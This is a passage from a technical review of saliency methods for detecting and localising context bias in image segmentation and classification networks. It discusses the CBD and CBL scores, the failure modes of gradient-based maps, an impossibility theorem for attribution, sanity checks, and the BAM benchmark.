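
The optimised mask clearly separated biased from unbiased digits at both bias strengths. Under a weak bias, its context saliency scores also tended to be higher for digits whose IoU dropped more without their texture.

The paper's introduction calls gradient-based techniques "ill-suited" for detecting context bias. In this experiment, that is fair for vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad but too broad for integrated gradients, which can detect the bias, according to the paper's supplement. The case against integrated gradients is more about localisation.

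### Localisation

CBD does not consider where in the context the saliency lies. The context bias localisation score, or CBL, measures the share of the context saliency that falls in the correct half:

CBL = ‖C_bias ∘ M‖₁ / ‖C ∘ M‖₁.

C_bias marks the half of the background with the planted texture, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before.

Here is an invented context map of 4 × 4 blocks, the resolution Hoyer and colleagues used. The planted texture fills the upper half of the background, and the digit covers the four blocks in the middle.

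| Block row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half, first row | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Upper half, second row | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Lower half, third row | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Lower half, fourth row | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The upper half contains 1.8 of the total saliency of 3.0, so the CBL is 0.6. The context has 12 blocks, so the CBD is 3.0/12 = 0.25. Doubling every number in the map would double the CBD and leave the CBL unchanged.

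A map that carries no information about the texture gets a CBL of about 0.5 on average, because the texture is equally likely to be in either half. If the map spreads its saliency evenly, each half's share is proportional to its visible background, so the shares may differ slightly when a digit covers more of one half. For example, if a digit leaves 1,500 background pixels in the upper half and 1,700 in the lower, an even map scores 0.47 when the texture is above and 0.53 when it is below, which averages 0.5. A map that always puts all of its saliency in the upper half also averages 0.5, because it scores 1 when the texture is above and 0 when it is below.

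All three gradient methods scored close to this chance level, while the optimised mask scored above 0.9 under both the strong and the weak bias. The scores for vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad depended strongly on the texture, and with some textures the maps even favoured the wrong half. The scores for integrated gradients depended less on the texture and stayed slightly above chance.

Integrated gradients therefore gave biased digits high scores without concentrating on the texture responsible. A user might learn from such maps that a digit's context matters, but almost nothing about whether the cause is above or below the digit. Vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad could even direct the user to the wrong half.

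The localisation task was also easy by practical standards, since a method only had to identify the correct half of an image, with 2,048 pixels in each half. A CBL above 0.9 shows that the optimised mask found the correct half, but not that it could trace the outline of a small object, such as a watermark in a corner. The gradient methods' failure is worse because the task was easy.

An optimised mask can be empty if the network keeps its prediction without any context. CBL is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the score above 0.9 presumably describes only images in which the mask kept some context.

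### Fairness of the comparison

Hoyer and colleagues designed the images, the two scores, the context versions of the gradient methods and the winning method. This can unintentionally favour their own method, for instance if they choose its settings with more care. The comparison also drew questions in peer review for the NeurIPS conference. One reviewer questioned how the gradient methods relate to a method that alters the image, and later noted that the authors' reply contained a comparative analysis. Another found it unclear how to set λ, the weight of the penalty that keeps the optimised mask small. A third found the results convincing. The summary recommending acceptance praised the execution but described the technical novelty as "not amazing".

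#### Settings

The optimised mask received several refinements that the gradient maps did not.

| Choice | Optimised context mask | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement for missing context | The best of five grey levels for each image | Zero as the baseline of integrated gradients; none for the other two |
| Small values | Set to zero below 0.2 at each step | Kept |
| Edge of the digit | Thin rim of the predicted digit left out | Whole predicted digit |
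| Search over settings | λ, learning rate and starting value | One setting per method |

Hoyer and colleagues chose the mask's settings by watching the two terms of its optimisation objective and inspecting maps for a small set of images. They then varied these settings on five digits, five textures and three seeds. The mask performed similarly over a broad range, so its success does not seem to depend on one particular choice of settings. For integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, they report one setting each, within or near the ranges that the methods' inventors recommend.

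The treatment of small values could matter more than these settings. In the invented map above, removing all values below 0.3 leaves 1.4 in the upper half and 0.3 in the lower half, which raises the CBL from 0.6 to 0.82. A similar cutoff might have raised the CBL of gradient maps whose highest values lay in the correct half, but it would have lowered the CBL where the highest values lay in the wrong half, which may have been the case for some textures under vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad. Integrated gradients, with a CBL slightly above chance, had the most room for improvement, but the experiment does not show how much a cutoff would have helped.

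#### Resolution

Hoyer and colleagues also chose the 4 × 4 resolution because of the mask. They optimised the mask at this resolution to keep it from exploiting tiny, meaningless patterns, and reduced the gradient maps to match. A user accustomed to detailed gradient maps might suspect that the reduction destroyed useful information.

Block averaging can hardly explain the poor localisation. The blocks are 16 pixels high, so the boundary between the second and third rows lies at pixel 32, where the two textures meet. Averaging within a block therefore cannot move saliency from one half to the other. The dilution in blocks that straddle the digit's edge affects both halves. The CBL would have been much the same with full-resolution maps.

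#### The scale of the gradient

CBD depends on the scale of the map, so it is a questionable measure for gradients. The optimised mask's values always lie between 0 and 1, whereas gradients have no fixed range, and the gradient of a softmax probability shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If the planted texture makes the network more confident about a 2, it may lower the CBD of the 2 even though the network relies on the texture. Some of the unreliability in detection could therefore come from the score rather than the saliency pattern in the maps.

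Dividing the context saliency by the saliency of the whole image, including the digit, could reduce this problem, because a change in confidence that makes the whole map fainter would largely cancel out. Hoyer and colleagues did not report such a relative score, so it is unknown whether vanilla gradients or SmoothGrad would have detected the bias with it.

CBD also does not allow a direct comparison between methods. Suppose a single block of the planted texture in the invented image is enough to preserve the prediction. A mask that keeps this block with the value 1 and drops everything else has a CBD of 1/12, or about 0.08, and a perfect CBL. The diffuse map in the table has a CBD three times as high and a much worse CBL. For the optimised mask, CBD also depends on λ, since a larger penalty yields a smaller mask. The meaningful comparison is between biased and unbiased digits under the same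 method and settings.

CBL does not depend on the scale of the map, so the gradient methods' near-chance CBL values must reflect where the saliency lies.

### Saliency on the context of unbiased digits

In this experiment, a high CBD for an unbiased digit counts as a weakness of the method, but some of this saliency may be correct. The networks with a bias towards the 9 also got worse at segmenting the 4 on unbiased images, most likely because the 9's texture sometimes surrounded the 4. Their output for the 4 therefore depended on context as well, even though no texture was tied to that digit.

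The optimised mask does not reveal this effect because, as Hoyer and colleagues explain, it finds only context that is present in the image and supports the prediction. In the strongly biased test images, the 9's texture never appears with a 4, so the mask cannot mark it, even though adding that texture could change the prediction from 4 to 9. A gradient map could in principle reflect this effect, because it measures how the output would respond to a change in the background. It is unclear whether such effects caused the high scores that integrated gradients gave unbiased digits. If they did, the scores should have been highest for digits that resemble the biased one, but Hoyer and colleagues do not report that pattern.

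The background of an unbiased digit might also matter for a more ordinary reason. To find the edge of a textured digit on a textured background, a network has to compare pixels on both sides of the edge. Changing the pixels just outside the digit may therefore change the output, in which case a gradient map that marks them is correct. The optimised mask avoids this by putting the digit on plain grey, in the shade that best preserves the prediction. The edge is then clear enough for the network to find without context.

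The two kinds of method therefore measure different things. The mask shows which context the network needs to keep its prediction when everything else around the digit is plain grey. Gradient maps show how strongly the output responds to changes in the existing background. The mask's measurement is better suited to finding a planted association between a texture and a digit, and the benchmark favours it. A high score for an unbiased digit is a false alarm about context bias, but the network may still depend on context for that digit. This weakens the case against integrated gradients as a measure of dependence, but it does not help a user find the biased class.

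### From textured digits to photographs

The images differ from photographs in ways that could make the test either too easy or too hard. They contain one object, two background areas and no other objects that might compete for saliency. The planted texture fills half of the background, while real context may be a bicycle or a small sign. These differences should all help a saliency method.

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) offers some evidence that saliency methods perform worse on realistic backgrounds. The study tested them on images of text and boxes, first on black and then on photographs of baseball stadiums. With the photographs, all methods fell far short of the study's threshold even in simple settings, which was not the case on black. The study concludes that performance would probably decline further in still more realistic images, and that consistent success on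 synthetic images is a step towards success on real ones. By this reasoning, the failure of gradient maps on textured digits suggests that they may also fail on photographs, while the optimised mask's success on the digits is only a first step towards showing that it works on photographs.

But the digit images may also be unusually hard for gradient methods. Fine, regular textures fill them, and Hoyer and colleagues attribute these methods' errors to such patterns. Many photographs have large smooth areas, such as sky or asphalt. Vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad might behave more consistently there, or they might systematically overlook a smooth background that the network relies on. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because all its contexts are textures from the same pool.

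*Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (2025) uses more realistic images with deliberate biases. The images come from a synthetic counterpart of a well-known collection of German traffic signs, which allows exact labels and control over the correlation between sign and background. The paper studies classification and does not repeat the digit experiment.

### Later work on the benchmark

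A limited search found no evidence that another group had repeated the experiment, and no published criticism of the benchmark. The results come from a single 2019 study of networks that were already a few years old at the time.

Other researchers working on the same problem used data other than the textured digits. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, adapted a different gradient-based method to segmentation and tried it on Cityscapes street scenes. They described the optimised mask as independent, concurrent work aimed at contextual biases, and planned to evaluate their own method on "a suitable synthetic dataset". Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024), in *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation*, built directly on the optimised mask. They let the mask remove parts of the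 object as well as its surroundings, to find out whether a network needs the whole object. They tested their method on artificial triangles, everyday photographs and medical scans.

Anyone repeating the experiment can start from the original image generator, Bosch Research's *GridSaliency-ToyDatasetGen* (2019). Its documentation covers only image creation, so they would have to rebuild the networks, the maps and the two scores from the description in the paper. Bosch Research last changed the code in November 2019 and has archived it.

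## Why gradient maps misreport context

In the textured-digit experiment, vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad did not reliably detect the planted texture, and no gradient method located it much better than chance. At least five properties of gradient maps could cause such failures. Some follow from the formulas alone, and others were measured on other networks. The digit experiment did not separate their effects, so they are all only proposed explanations of its results, though some fit better than others.

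### Sensitivity without contribution

A gradient measures how strongly the score responds to a change in a pixel, which can differ greatly from what the pixel contributes to the score. Suppose two context pixels have the value 1 and weights of 5 and −5. Together they contribute 5 − 5 = 0, so blacking out both leaves the score unchanged, yet their absolute gradients add up to 10. Two more context pixels, each with a value of 1 and a weight of 1, together contribute 2 and have a total saliency of 2. If these four pixels make up the whole context, 83% of the context saliency lies on the first pair, which contributes nothing to the score.

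The gradients are correct. Darkening only the first pixel would lower the score by 5, so the score does depend on the contrast between the two pixels. The error comes from reading a region's share of the saliency as its share of the influence on this prediction. SmoothGrad has the same problem, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the same at every noisy copy of the image. The original integrated gradients method assigns 5 and −5 to the first pair, which add up to zero, but a context map adds their absolute values, which again gives 10.

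Filters that detect edges combine positive and negative weights in this way, which may explain why fine textures receive such high saliency. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) derived the gradient for a simple convolutional network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nearby filter responses are positive. That pattern, and therefore the gradient, is constant within a uniform area and changes at edges.

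The one-dimensional filter (−1, 2, −1) shows what happens on a texture. On a uniform stretch, every response and gradient is 0. On stripes of alternating 0 and 1, the response is 2 at each bright pixel and −2 at each dark one, so only the bright positions stay active. The gradient is then 2 at bright pixels and −2 at dark ones, and every striped pixel has an absolute saliency of 2. The filter does this without training, so it would give any fine stripes a high saliency, whether or not they had ever appeared with a particular class.

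Keeping the signs would not solve the problem, because the signed gradients of the stripes average to zero over a block. The map would be blank even though this network's score comes entirely from the stripes.

The arithmetic is certain, but the derivation is for one layer. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar might apply to deeper networks. If it does, a background's saliency would depend heavily on the fineness and contrast of its texture. That would fit the digit results, where the scores for vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad varied widely between textures even though the networks had learned a similar bias with each.

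### Confidence shrinks the map

The context maps of the digits are computed from gradients of softmax probabilities, which include the factor P(1 − P). This factor falls from 0.21 at P = 0.7 to about 0.01 at P = 0.99, so a context bias that makes the network more confident can shrink the values in the map that should reveal the bias.

Let o be the strength of the object's evidence and t the strength of a background texture, both equal to 1 in the image. With two classes, the probability of the explained class is P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is that class's score minus the other's. A biased network computes z = 0.85o + 3.75t, and an unbiased one computes z = 0.85o + 0.2t.

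| | Biased network | Unbiased network |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the texture | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Probability without the texture | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Drop when the texture disappears | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Vanilla gradient of P for t | 0.037 | 0.038 |
| Average gradient of P for t, from black to the full image | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Removing the texture has seven times as large an effect in the biased network as in the other, but the vanilla gradient is nearly the same in both. SmoothGrad gives a similar result if the noise is too weak to make the biased network's prediction uncertain. Averaging over dimmed copies of the image, as in the version of integrated gradients that Hoyer and colleagues used, makes the difference visible again, because the dimmed copies pass through the range in which the prediction is uncertain. This agrees with the finding that integrated gradients detected the bias better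 than the other two methods.

For a single output with two classes, the factor P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability of one class, scales every pixel of a vanilla gradient map equally. Saturation shrinks this factor, which could explain why vanilla gradients detected the bias poorly. It doesn't explain why they located the bias poorly, because the pixels' relative values stay the same.

In segmentation, the map averages over many output pixels, each weighted by its own factor p(1 − p), where p is the pixel's predicted probability. Suppose an object has 400 output pixels, of which 380 have a probability of 0.99 and 20 along the edge have a probability of 0.7. The 20 edge pixels carry 53% of the total weight, because 20 × 0.21 is 4.2 and 380 × 0.0099 is about 3.8. The context map therefore mostly shows which context affects the predictions at the object's edge, and shows little of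 what supports the confident predictions in the rest of the object.

The explanation above is derived rather than measured. Recomputing the digit maps from raw class scores would show how much saturation contributed to the failures, because the gradient of the raw score z with respect to the texture is 3.75 in the biased network and 0.2 in the unbiased one.

### The meaning of zero

The original integrated gradients method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline, so changing how a computer stores the image can alter the map.

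Suppose a network's score is twice the value of an object pixel plus the value of a road pixel. If the object is white (1) and the road is black (0), the score is 2 × 1 + 0 = 2, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros assign 2 to the object and 0 to the road. Subtracting 1 from every pixel value, so that black is −1 and white is 0, and adding 3 to the network's constant term leaves every picture's score unchanged. This picture's score is now 2 × 0 − 1 + 3 = 2. But with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients now assign 0 to the object and −1 to the road, so the context's share of the absolute attribution rises from 0% to 100%.

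In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for values from −1 to 0 by adjusting only the constants in the first layer. The two networks gave identical outputs, with 98.3% accuracy, and identical vanilla gradient maps. But maps made by multiplying the gradients by the input differed between the networks, as did integrated gradients maps with a baseline of zeros.

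Integrated gradients with a black baseline gave the same maps after this shift, because the value for black shifted with the images. Kindermans and colleagues then added a picture of a checkered box to every image and again adjusted the constants to compensate. With this change the black baseline also failed, and the map showed the checkered box even though it had no effect on the prediction.

One objection is that the test shifts the data but not the baseline. If the same shift m is added to the image x and the baseline x′, the difference is (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′, and the map stays the same. The experiment therefore proves that an array of zeros, or any other default baseline, has meaning only relative to how the data are encoded, and that users need a reason for the baseline they choose. It does not prove that integrated gradients contradict themselves.

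The version without the difference factor is less sensitive to the encoding. In the example, the average gradients are 2 and 1 in both encodings. In a nonlinear network they could still change, because a baseline of zeros would represent white instead of black, and the path would run through brightened copies of the image instead of dimmed ones. The baseline is unlikely to explain why the digit maps located the texture so poorly, since vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad have no baseline and also failed at this.

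### Feature leakage

A gradient map can highlight a place where the deciding feature is absent but could have appeared. Suppose an image has two blocks. One of them, chosen at random, contains the signal, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The empty block has the value 0. The network f = x₁ + x₂ classifies every image correctly. For the image (1, 0), all the evidence is in the first block, but the gradient is 1 for both blocks.

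Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, call this feature leakage, because features from other images leak into the current image's map. They made each image by stacking two blocks. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other held a square patch of lines that was the same for both classes. The digit was on top in half of the images. Their networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the patch left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the vanilla gradients of both a fully connected and a convolutional network highlighted the patch as well as the digit.

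In a control experiment, Shah and colleagues placed the digit above the patch in every image. The gradients of newly trained networks highlighted the digit and suppressed the patch. The patch was the same in both experiments, so its lines alone cannot explain the earlier result. Unlike in the earlier experiment, a digit never appeared in the lower position.

They also proved a version of the effect for a simplified dataset. Each input consists of d blocks. The signal is in one of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, and all other blocks contain only weak noise. For a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large in each of the first d/2 blocks and zero in the rest. The gradient therefore rules out the blocks where the signal never occurs, but does not show which of the remaining blocks contains it.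 The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training always finds it. In an experiment with ten blocks and a hidden layer of 10,000 units, the trained network did behave this way, giving all five possible positions equal weight.

Of the five causes, leakage best matches the digit results. Hoyer and colleagues placed the planted texture in a randomly chosen half of the background, just as Shah and colleagues placed the digit in a randomly chosen block. If the gradient marks every position where the texture could appear, both halves get the same saliency and CBL is about 0.5, which is close to what all three methods scored. But the theorem covers only vanilla gradients and a much simpler network, so leakage is only a possible explanation here. Retraining the digit networks with the texture always in the upper half would test it. If CBL rose well above the share of saliency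 that the reference model puts in the upper half, leakage would be the likely cause.

Whether leakage is an error depends on what the map is for. Putting a digit in place of the patch could change the network's output, so the output does depend on that region's content. Shah and colleagues accept that the behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but they consider it misleading for a user who wants to know which parts of *this* image mattered. The same distinction between dependence and localisation applies to context maps. A gradient in the half without the texture may correctly indicate that the network would respond to the texture if it were there, while misreporting where the texture is.

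Shah and colleagues also tested vanilla gradients on ordinary images. They ranked each image's pixels by absolute gradient, trained a new network on only the top-ranked pixels, and measured its accuracy. They did the same with the bottom-ranked pixels and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. A useful ranking should give a positive difference. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever they kept less than about 40% of the pixels. In those cases, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest. The result is not universal, since a simpler network had a positive difference on photographs of house numbers.

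These gradients came from raw class scores, so explaining raw scores instead of probabilities does not fix the ranking. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test is weakened by its assumption that the newly trained networks use the same features as the original one.

### Visual salience

Attribution methods may highlight bright or sharply outlined parts of an image regardless of what the network has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) argue that these visual features are the main influence on several popular methods. They tested integrated gradients and four other methods, but not vanilla gradients or SmoothGrad.

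Their first study used 4,800 photographs of cats and as many of dogs. They made three versions of the data by adding a translucent watermark at a fixed position near the top:

- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the class.
- In the balanced version, half of each class had it, so it carried no information about the class.
- The third version had no watermarks.

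They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five divisions of the data and five random starting points.

The networks' reliance on the watermark was tested using the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Guessing gives 0.5. The networks trained on confounded data scored 0.92 on similar data but 0.79 on balanced data, so they had learned to use the watermark. The networks trained on balanced data scored about 0.89 on all three versions.

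Clark and colleagues then computed maps for the same test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. Adding the watermark raised this ratio from around 1 to around 2, whichever data the network was trained on. The networks trained on images without watermarks had the highest ratios.

For integrated gradients, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 64% of the variation in the ratio, while whether training was confounded or balanced explained only 2%. The ratio was slightly higher after confounded training. This difference was statistically significant, but the two distributions were hard to tell apart by eye. A highlighted watermark in a map would therefore have been almost no evidence of whether the network was biased towards it.

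Integrated gradients can misreport context because it multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. Suppose a watermark raises a pixel from 0.4 to 0.9 and the average gradient is 1 with or without it. With a baseline of zeros, the attribution rises from 0.4 to 0.9. If the picture is stored in reverse, with 0 for white and 1 for black, the same watermark lowers the pixel from 0.6 to 0.1, and the attribution falls.

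Clark and colleagues tried this reversal on their networks. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the watermark now lowered the ratio for integrated gradients after confounded and balanced training, and made no visible difference for the networks trained without watermarks. An edge detector gives the same result for both encodings. Clark and colleagues concluded that the stored brightness values influenced most of the methods more than sharp edges did. Two of the five methods still highlighted the watermark after the reversal, which suggests that edges influenced those two.

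In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole pictures, using 15,000 images of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. The networks relied on brightness so heavily that their score fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data. The researchers then measured how much of the attribution went to lightness rather than to hue and saturation. Integrated gradients gave lightness more attribution in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones, with no notable difference between networks that had learned the shortcut and those that had not.

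The measurements are strong evidence that integrated gradients with the difference factor cannot detect this kind of bias, but they do not show that every highlighted watermark was a mistake. A network trained without watermarks may respond to one because it is unfamiliar, and the score of those networks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had the watermark. A network trained on balanced data may use the watermark's pixels to infer what the animal underneath looks like. Clark and colleagues asked whether attribution follows information about the class, a narrower question than whether the output depends on the watermark.

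The results also do not apply directly to the digit experiment, which used a version of integrated gradients without the difference factor. That version could still respond to texture and edges through its gradients.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for one large family of methods, no rule for reading the maps can work for all networks.

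The theorem applies to methods that are linear as well as complete. Linearity means that if a network's output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole network. The original integrated gradients method has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory.

Two further assumptions are that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image usually does, and that the possible networks include functions made of a few straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent easily.

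Suppose a user wants to know whether a network responds to changes in a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, within a certain range around its present value. The user looks at the attributions and applies some rule to decide. Call the rule's sensitivity the lowest probability with which it flags a network that does respond, and its specificity the lowest probability with which it clears a network that does not. The theorem states that

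specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

No rule based on the attributions can guarantee a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 1. Flipping a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. So does flagging every network, which gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove by construction that, for any behaviour near the image and any attribution value, some network has both. This is possible because the attribution also depends on how the network behaves between the image and the baseline. Changing the function there can produce any attribution value without changing the network's behaviour near the image.

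Let c be the strength of a context feature, and let the network's output be f(c) = 4c(1 − c). The output is 0 at both c = 1 and the baseline c = 0, so the attribution to c must be 0 by completeness. Yet moving c from 1 to 0.5 raises the output from 0 to 1. A network whose output doesn't depend on c also gets an attribution of 0, so the attribution alone can't distinguish the two networks.

#### Methods outside the theorem

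Vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. In the example, the slope is 4 − 8c, so the vanilla gradient at c = 1 is −4, which reveals the dependence. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that vanilla gradients can always distinguish networks that respond to small enough changes from networks that don't. For larger changes, they can fail as badly as complete methods. At c = 0.5, the slope is 0, although removing the feature would lower the output by 1. Integrated gradients correctly give 1 at that point.

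The same limit applies to Hoyer and colleagues' version of integrated gradients, although it is not complete either. For a pixel that differs from the baseline, this version is the absolute value of the original attribution divided by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Any rule that uses this version is therefore also a rule that uses the original attribution. In the example, the average slope from 0 to 1 is again 0.

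The theorem concerns changes that stop short of the baseline, so it does not rule out using integrated gradients with a baseline that keeps the object and replaces only its surroundings. The attributions still sum to the effect of that one replacement, but their sum does not reliably indicate the effect of other changes to the context.

#### From the worst case to trained networks

A guarantee has to hold for every network in the class, including strange ones that training may never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case. They proved that, for a family of simple polynomials with random coefficients, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong in more than a quarter but fewer than half of cases.

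Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of three image collections: handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10. They varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range and tested whether the attributions could identify the pixels to which the output was most sensitive. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing, as the theorem would suggest. Vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad, which the theorem does not cover, did no better on images, but they sometimes did much better than chance on tables of data with around ten features. The researchers conjecture that networks for such data are simpler, so the slope at one point is a better guide to their behaviour nearby.

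Single pixels are a hard test because any one of them usually has very little effect on the output. A user checking for context bias cares about whole regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments do not show how well the methods would have ranked regions.

#### Running the network again

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to change the feature and run the network again, as often as necessary. They state a guarantee for networks whose output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. To detect whether the output moves by at least ε within a range δ, one tries n random values in that range. The procedure never flags a network that does not respond, and it flags one that does with a probability of at least

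1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 0.4, so five trials give a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary independently. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. A background has thousands of pixels, so trying every possible background this way is infeasible. But testing one particular change, such as replacing a road with a meadow, takes only one extra run per image.

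### Separating the method from the training

A saliency map can look wrong because the method is flawed, or because the map accurately shows that the network learned something unexpected. Destroying what a network has learned and building a network that needs no training are two kinds of experiment that help separate these possibilities.

#### Randomised networks

In a 2018 study, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. If a map stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise the shuffled labels.

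Vanilla gradients changed substantially in both tests, and SmoothGrad did in the test with shuffled labels. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In maps from Inception v3, a network for ImageNet photographs, the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several groups of layers were randomized. The ranking of pixels by signed attribution stopped resembling the original almost at once, but the ranking by absolute value stayed similar. Context maps use absolute values, so the ranking by absolute value is the relevant one.

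Adebayo and colleagues trace this to multiplying the gradients by the input. Even random gradients, when multiplied by a photograph, produce a noisy copy of it. This part of the map comes from the method, since it remains after everything the network learned has been removed. The explanation also fits the later watermark results, in which integrated gradients followed the brightness of the test image.

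Later work partly confirmed these tests but also limited what they can establish. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomisation and found that all methods that leave the gradients unmodified responded to it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the data. It compared networks trained on different tasks, using images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Vanilla gradients passed in that setting, and so did guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients and had failed the original tests.

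The same experiment provides some evidence in favour of gradient maps. One network was trained to name a digit and another to name a shape in the same images, and the maps highlighted whichever object determined the label. Gradient maps therefore do not always leak or follow the most conspicuous object. Passing a randomisation test is still a weak requirement, because it shows only that the map depends on the network in some way, and vanilla gradients pass it even though they leak.

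Leakage depends on the network as well as the method. Shah and colleagues also trained networks on images with small alterations chosen to cause as many errors as possible, which is called adversarial training. The vanilla gradients of these networks highlighted the digit and suppressed the patch. Since the method was the same, the difference must lie in what the networks had learned. Why adversarial training prevents leakage is an open question.

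#### Networks with hand-set weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a trained network could reach 100% accuracy on a designed dataset while using only the objects at the edge of the image and ignoring equally relevant ones in the centre. In *AttributionLab*, they therefore set every weight by hand instead of training the network, so there is no doubt about what it uses.

Zhang and colleagues' main network has 17 layers and counts the pixels of certain colours to find the most common one. Every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally, and the dark grey background (20 in each colour channel) does not matter at all. They added parts that respond erratically to any colour outside the designed set, to imitate the unpredictable behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar images.

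Integrated gradients failed the test with a black baseline and passed it with the true background colour as the baseline. The method multiplies the average gradient along the path from baseline to image by each pixel's difference from the baseline. A grey background pixel differs from black by 20 in each channel, so it can receive attribution, and between black and grey it passes through colours to which the network responds erratically. If the baseline is the background colour, the difference is zero and the background receives no attribution. The network was never trained, so the failure with the black baseline comes from the method's settings. The main results do not cover vanilla gradients or SmoothGrad.

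The successful baseline would be a poor choice for finding context bias, because it removes all attribution from the background whether or not the network uses it. It worked in this test because Zhang and colleagues already knew that the background was irrelevant, whereas someone checking for context dependence is trying to find out whether it is.

Their network also exposed a problem with editing an image and rerunning the network. A common way to rank attribution methods is to insert the highest-ranked pixels first and measure how quickly the output recovers. This ranking's correlation with the true one was 0.42 without the erratic parts and 0.02 with them. The output was reacting to unfamiliar colours as well as to the pixels that mattered. For the same reason, a change in output after a background edit is evidence of a learned context bias only if the edited image resembles what the network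 saw in training.

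## Objects and scenes in image classifiers

Textured digits make it clear what a map should mark, but they look little like photographs. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a benchmark called BAM from photographs while keeping control over which pixels a network needed. They cut objects out of one photo collection and pasted them at random positions into scenes from another. The ten object classes include backpacks, birds and dogs, and the ten scene classes include bedrooms, corn fields and bamboo forests. BAM has 100,000 images, 1,000 for each combination of object and scene class.

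Yang and Kim trained two copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on these images, one to classify the object and the other to classify the scene. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so neither label helps predict the other. The researchers removed the objects or turned the scenes grey to confirm that each network used only the part it was trained to classify.

| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
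|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. The object network therefore needs only the object, and the scene network needs only the scene. Greying out the scene raised the object network's accuracy by two points, so the scenes probably caused a few errors. That would be context dependence in a few images, but not context bias, because no scene is associated with a particular object.

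### Three measures for a map

For the scene network, the pasted object is a conspicuous distraction. Yang and Kim tested whether saliency maps give it more importance than it deserves. They scaled each map to values between 0 and 1, kept only positive attributions, and computed the average over the object's area:

g(f, x) = ‖I ∘ M(f, x)‖₁ / ‖I‖₁.

M(f, x) is the map of network f for image x, and I is 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere. The formula has the same form as CBD but covers the object instead of the context. G(f) is the average of g over correctly classified images.

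The **model contrast score** compares two networks on the same images:

MCS = G(f₁) − G(f₂).

If f₁ is the object network and f₂ the scene network, a good method should give a large positive difference.

The **input dependence rate** compares two images in the scene network. It is the share of image pairs for which

g(f, x with the object) < g(f, x without the object),

where both averages cover the same area. The object should get less saliency than the piece of scenery it hides, because the scenery helps the scene network and the object does not. A randomly placed mask scores about 50%.

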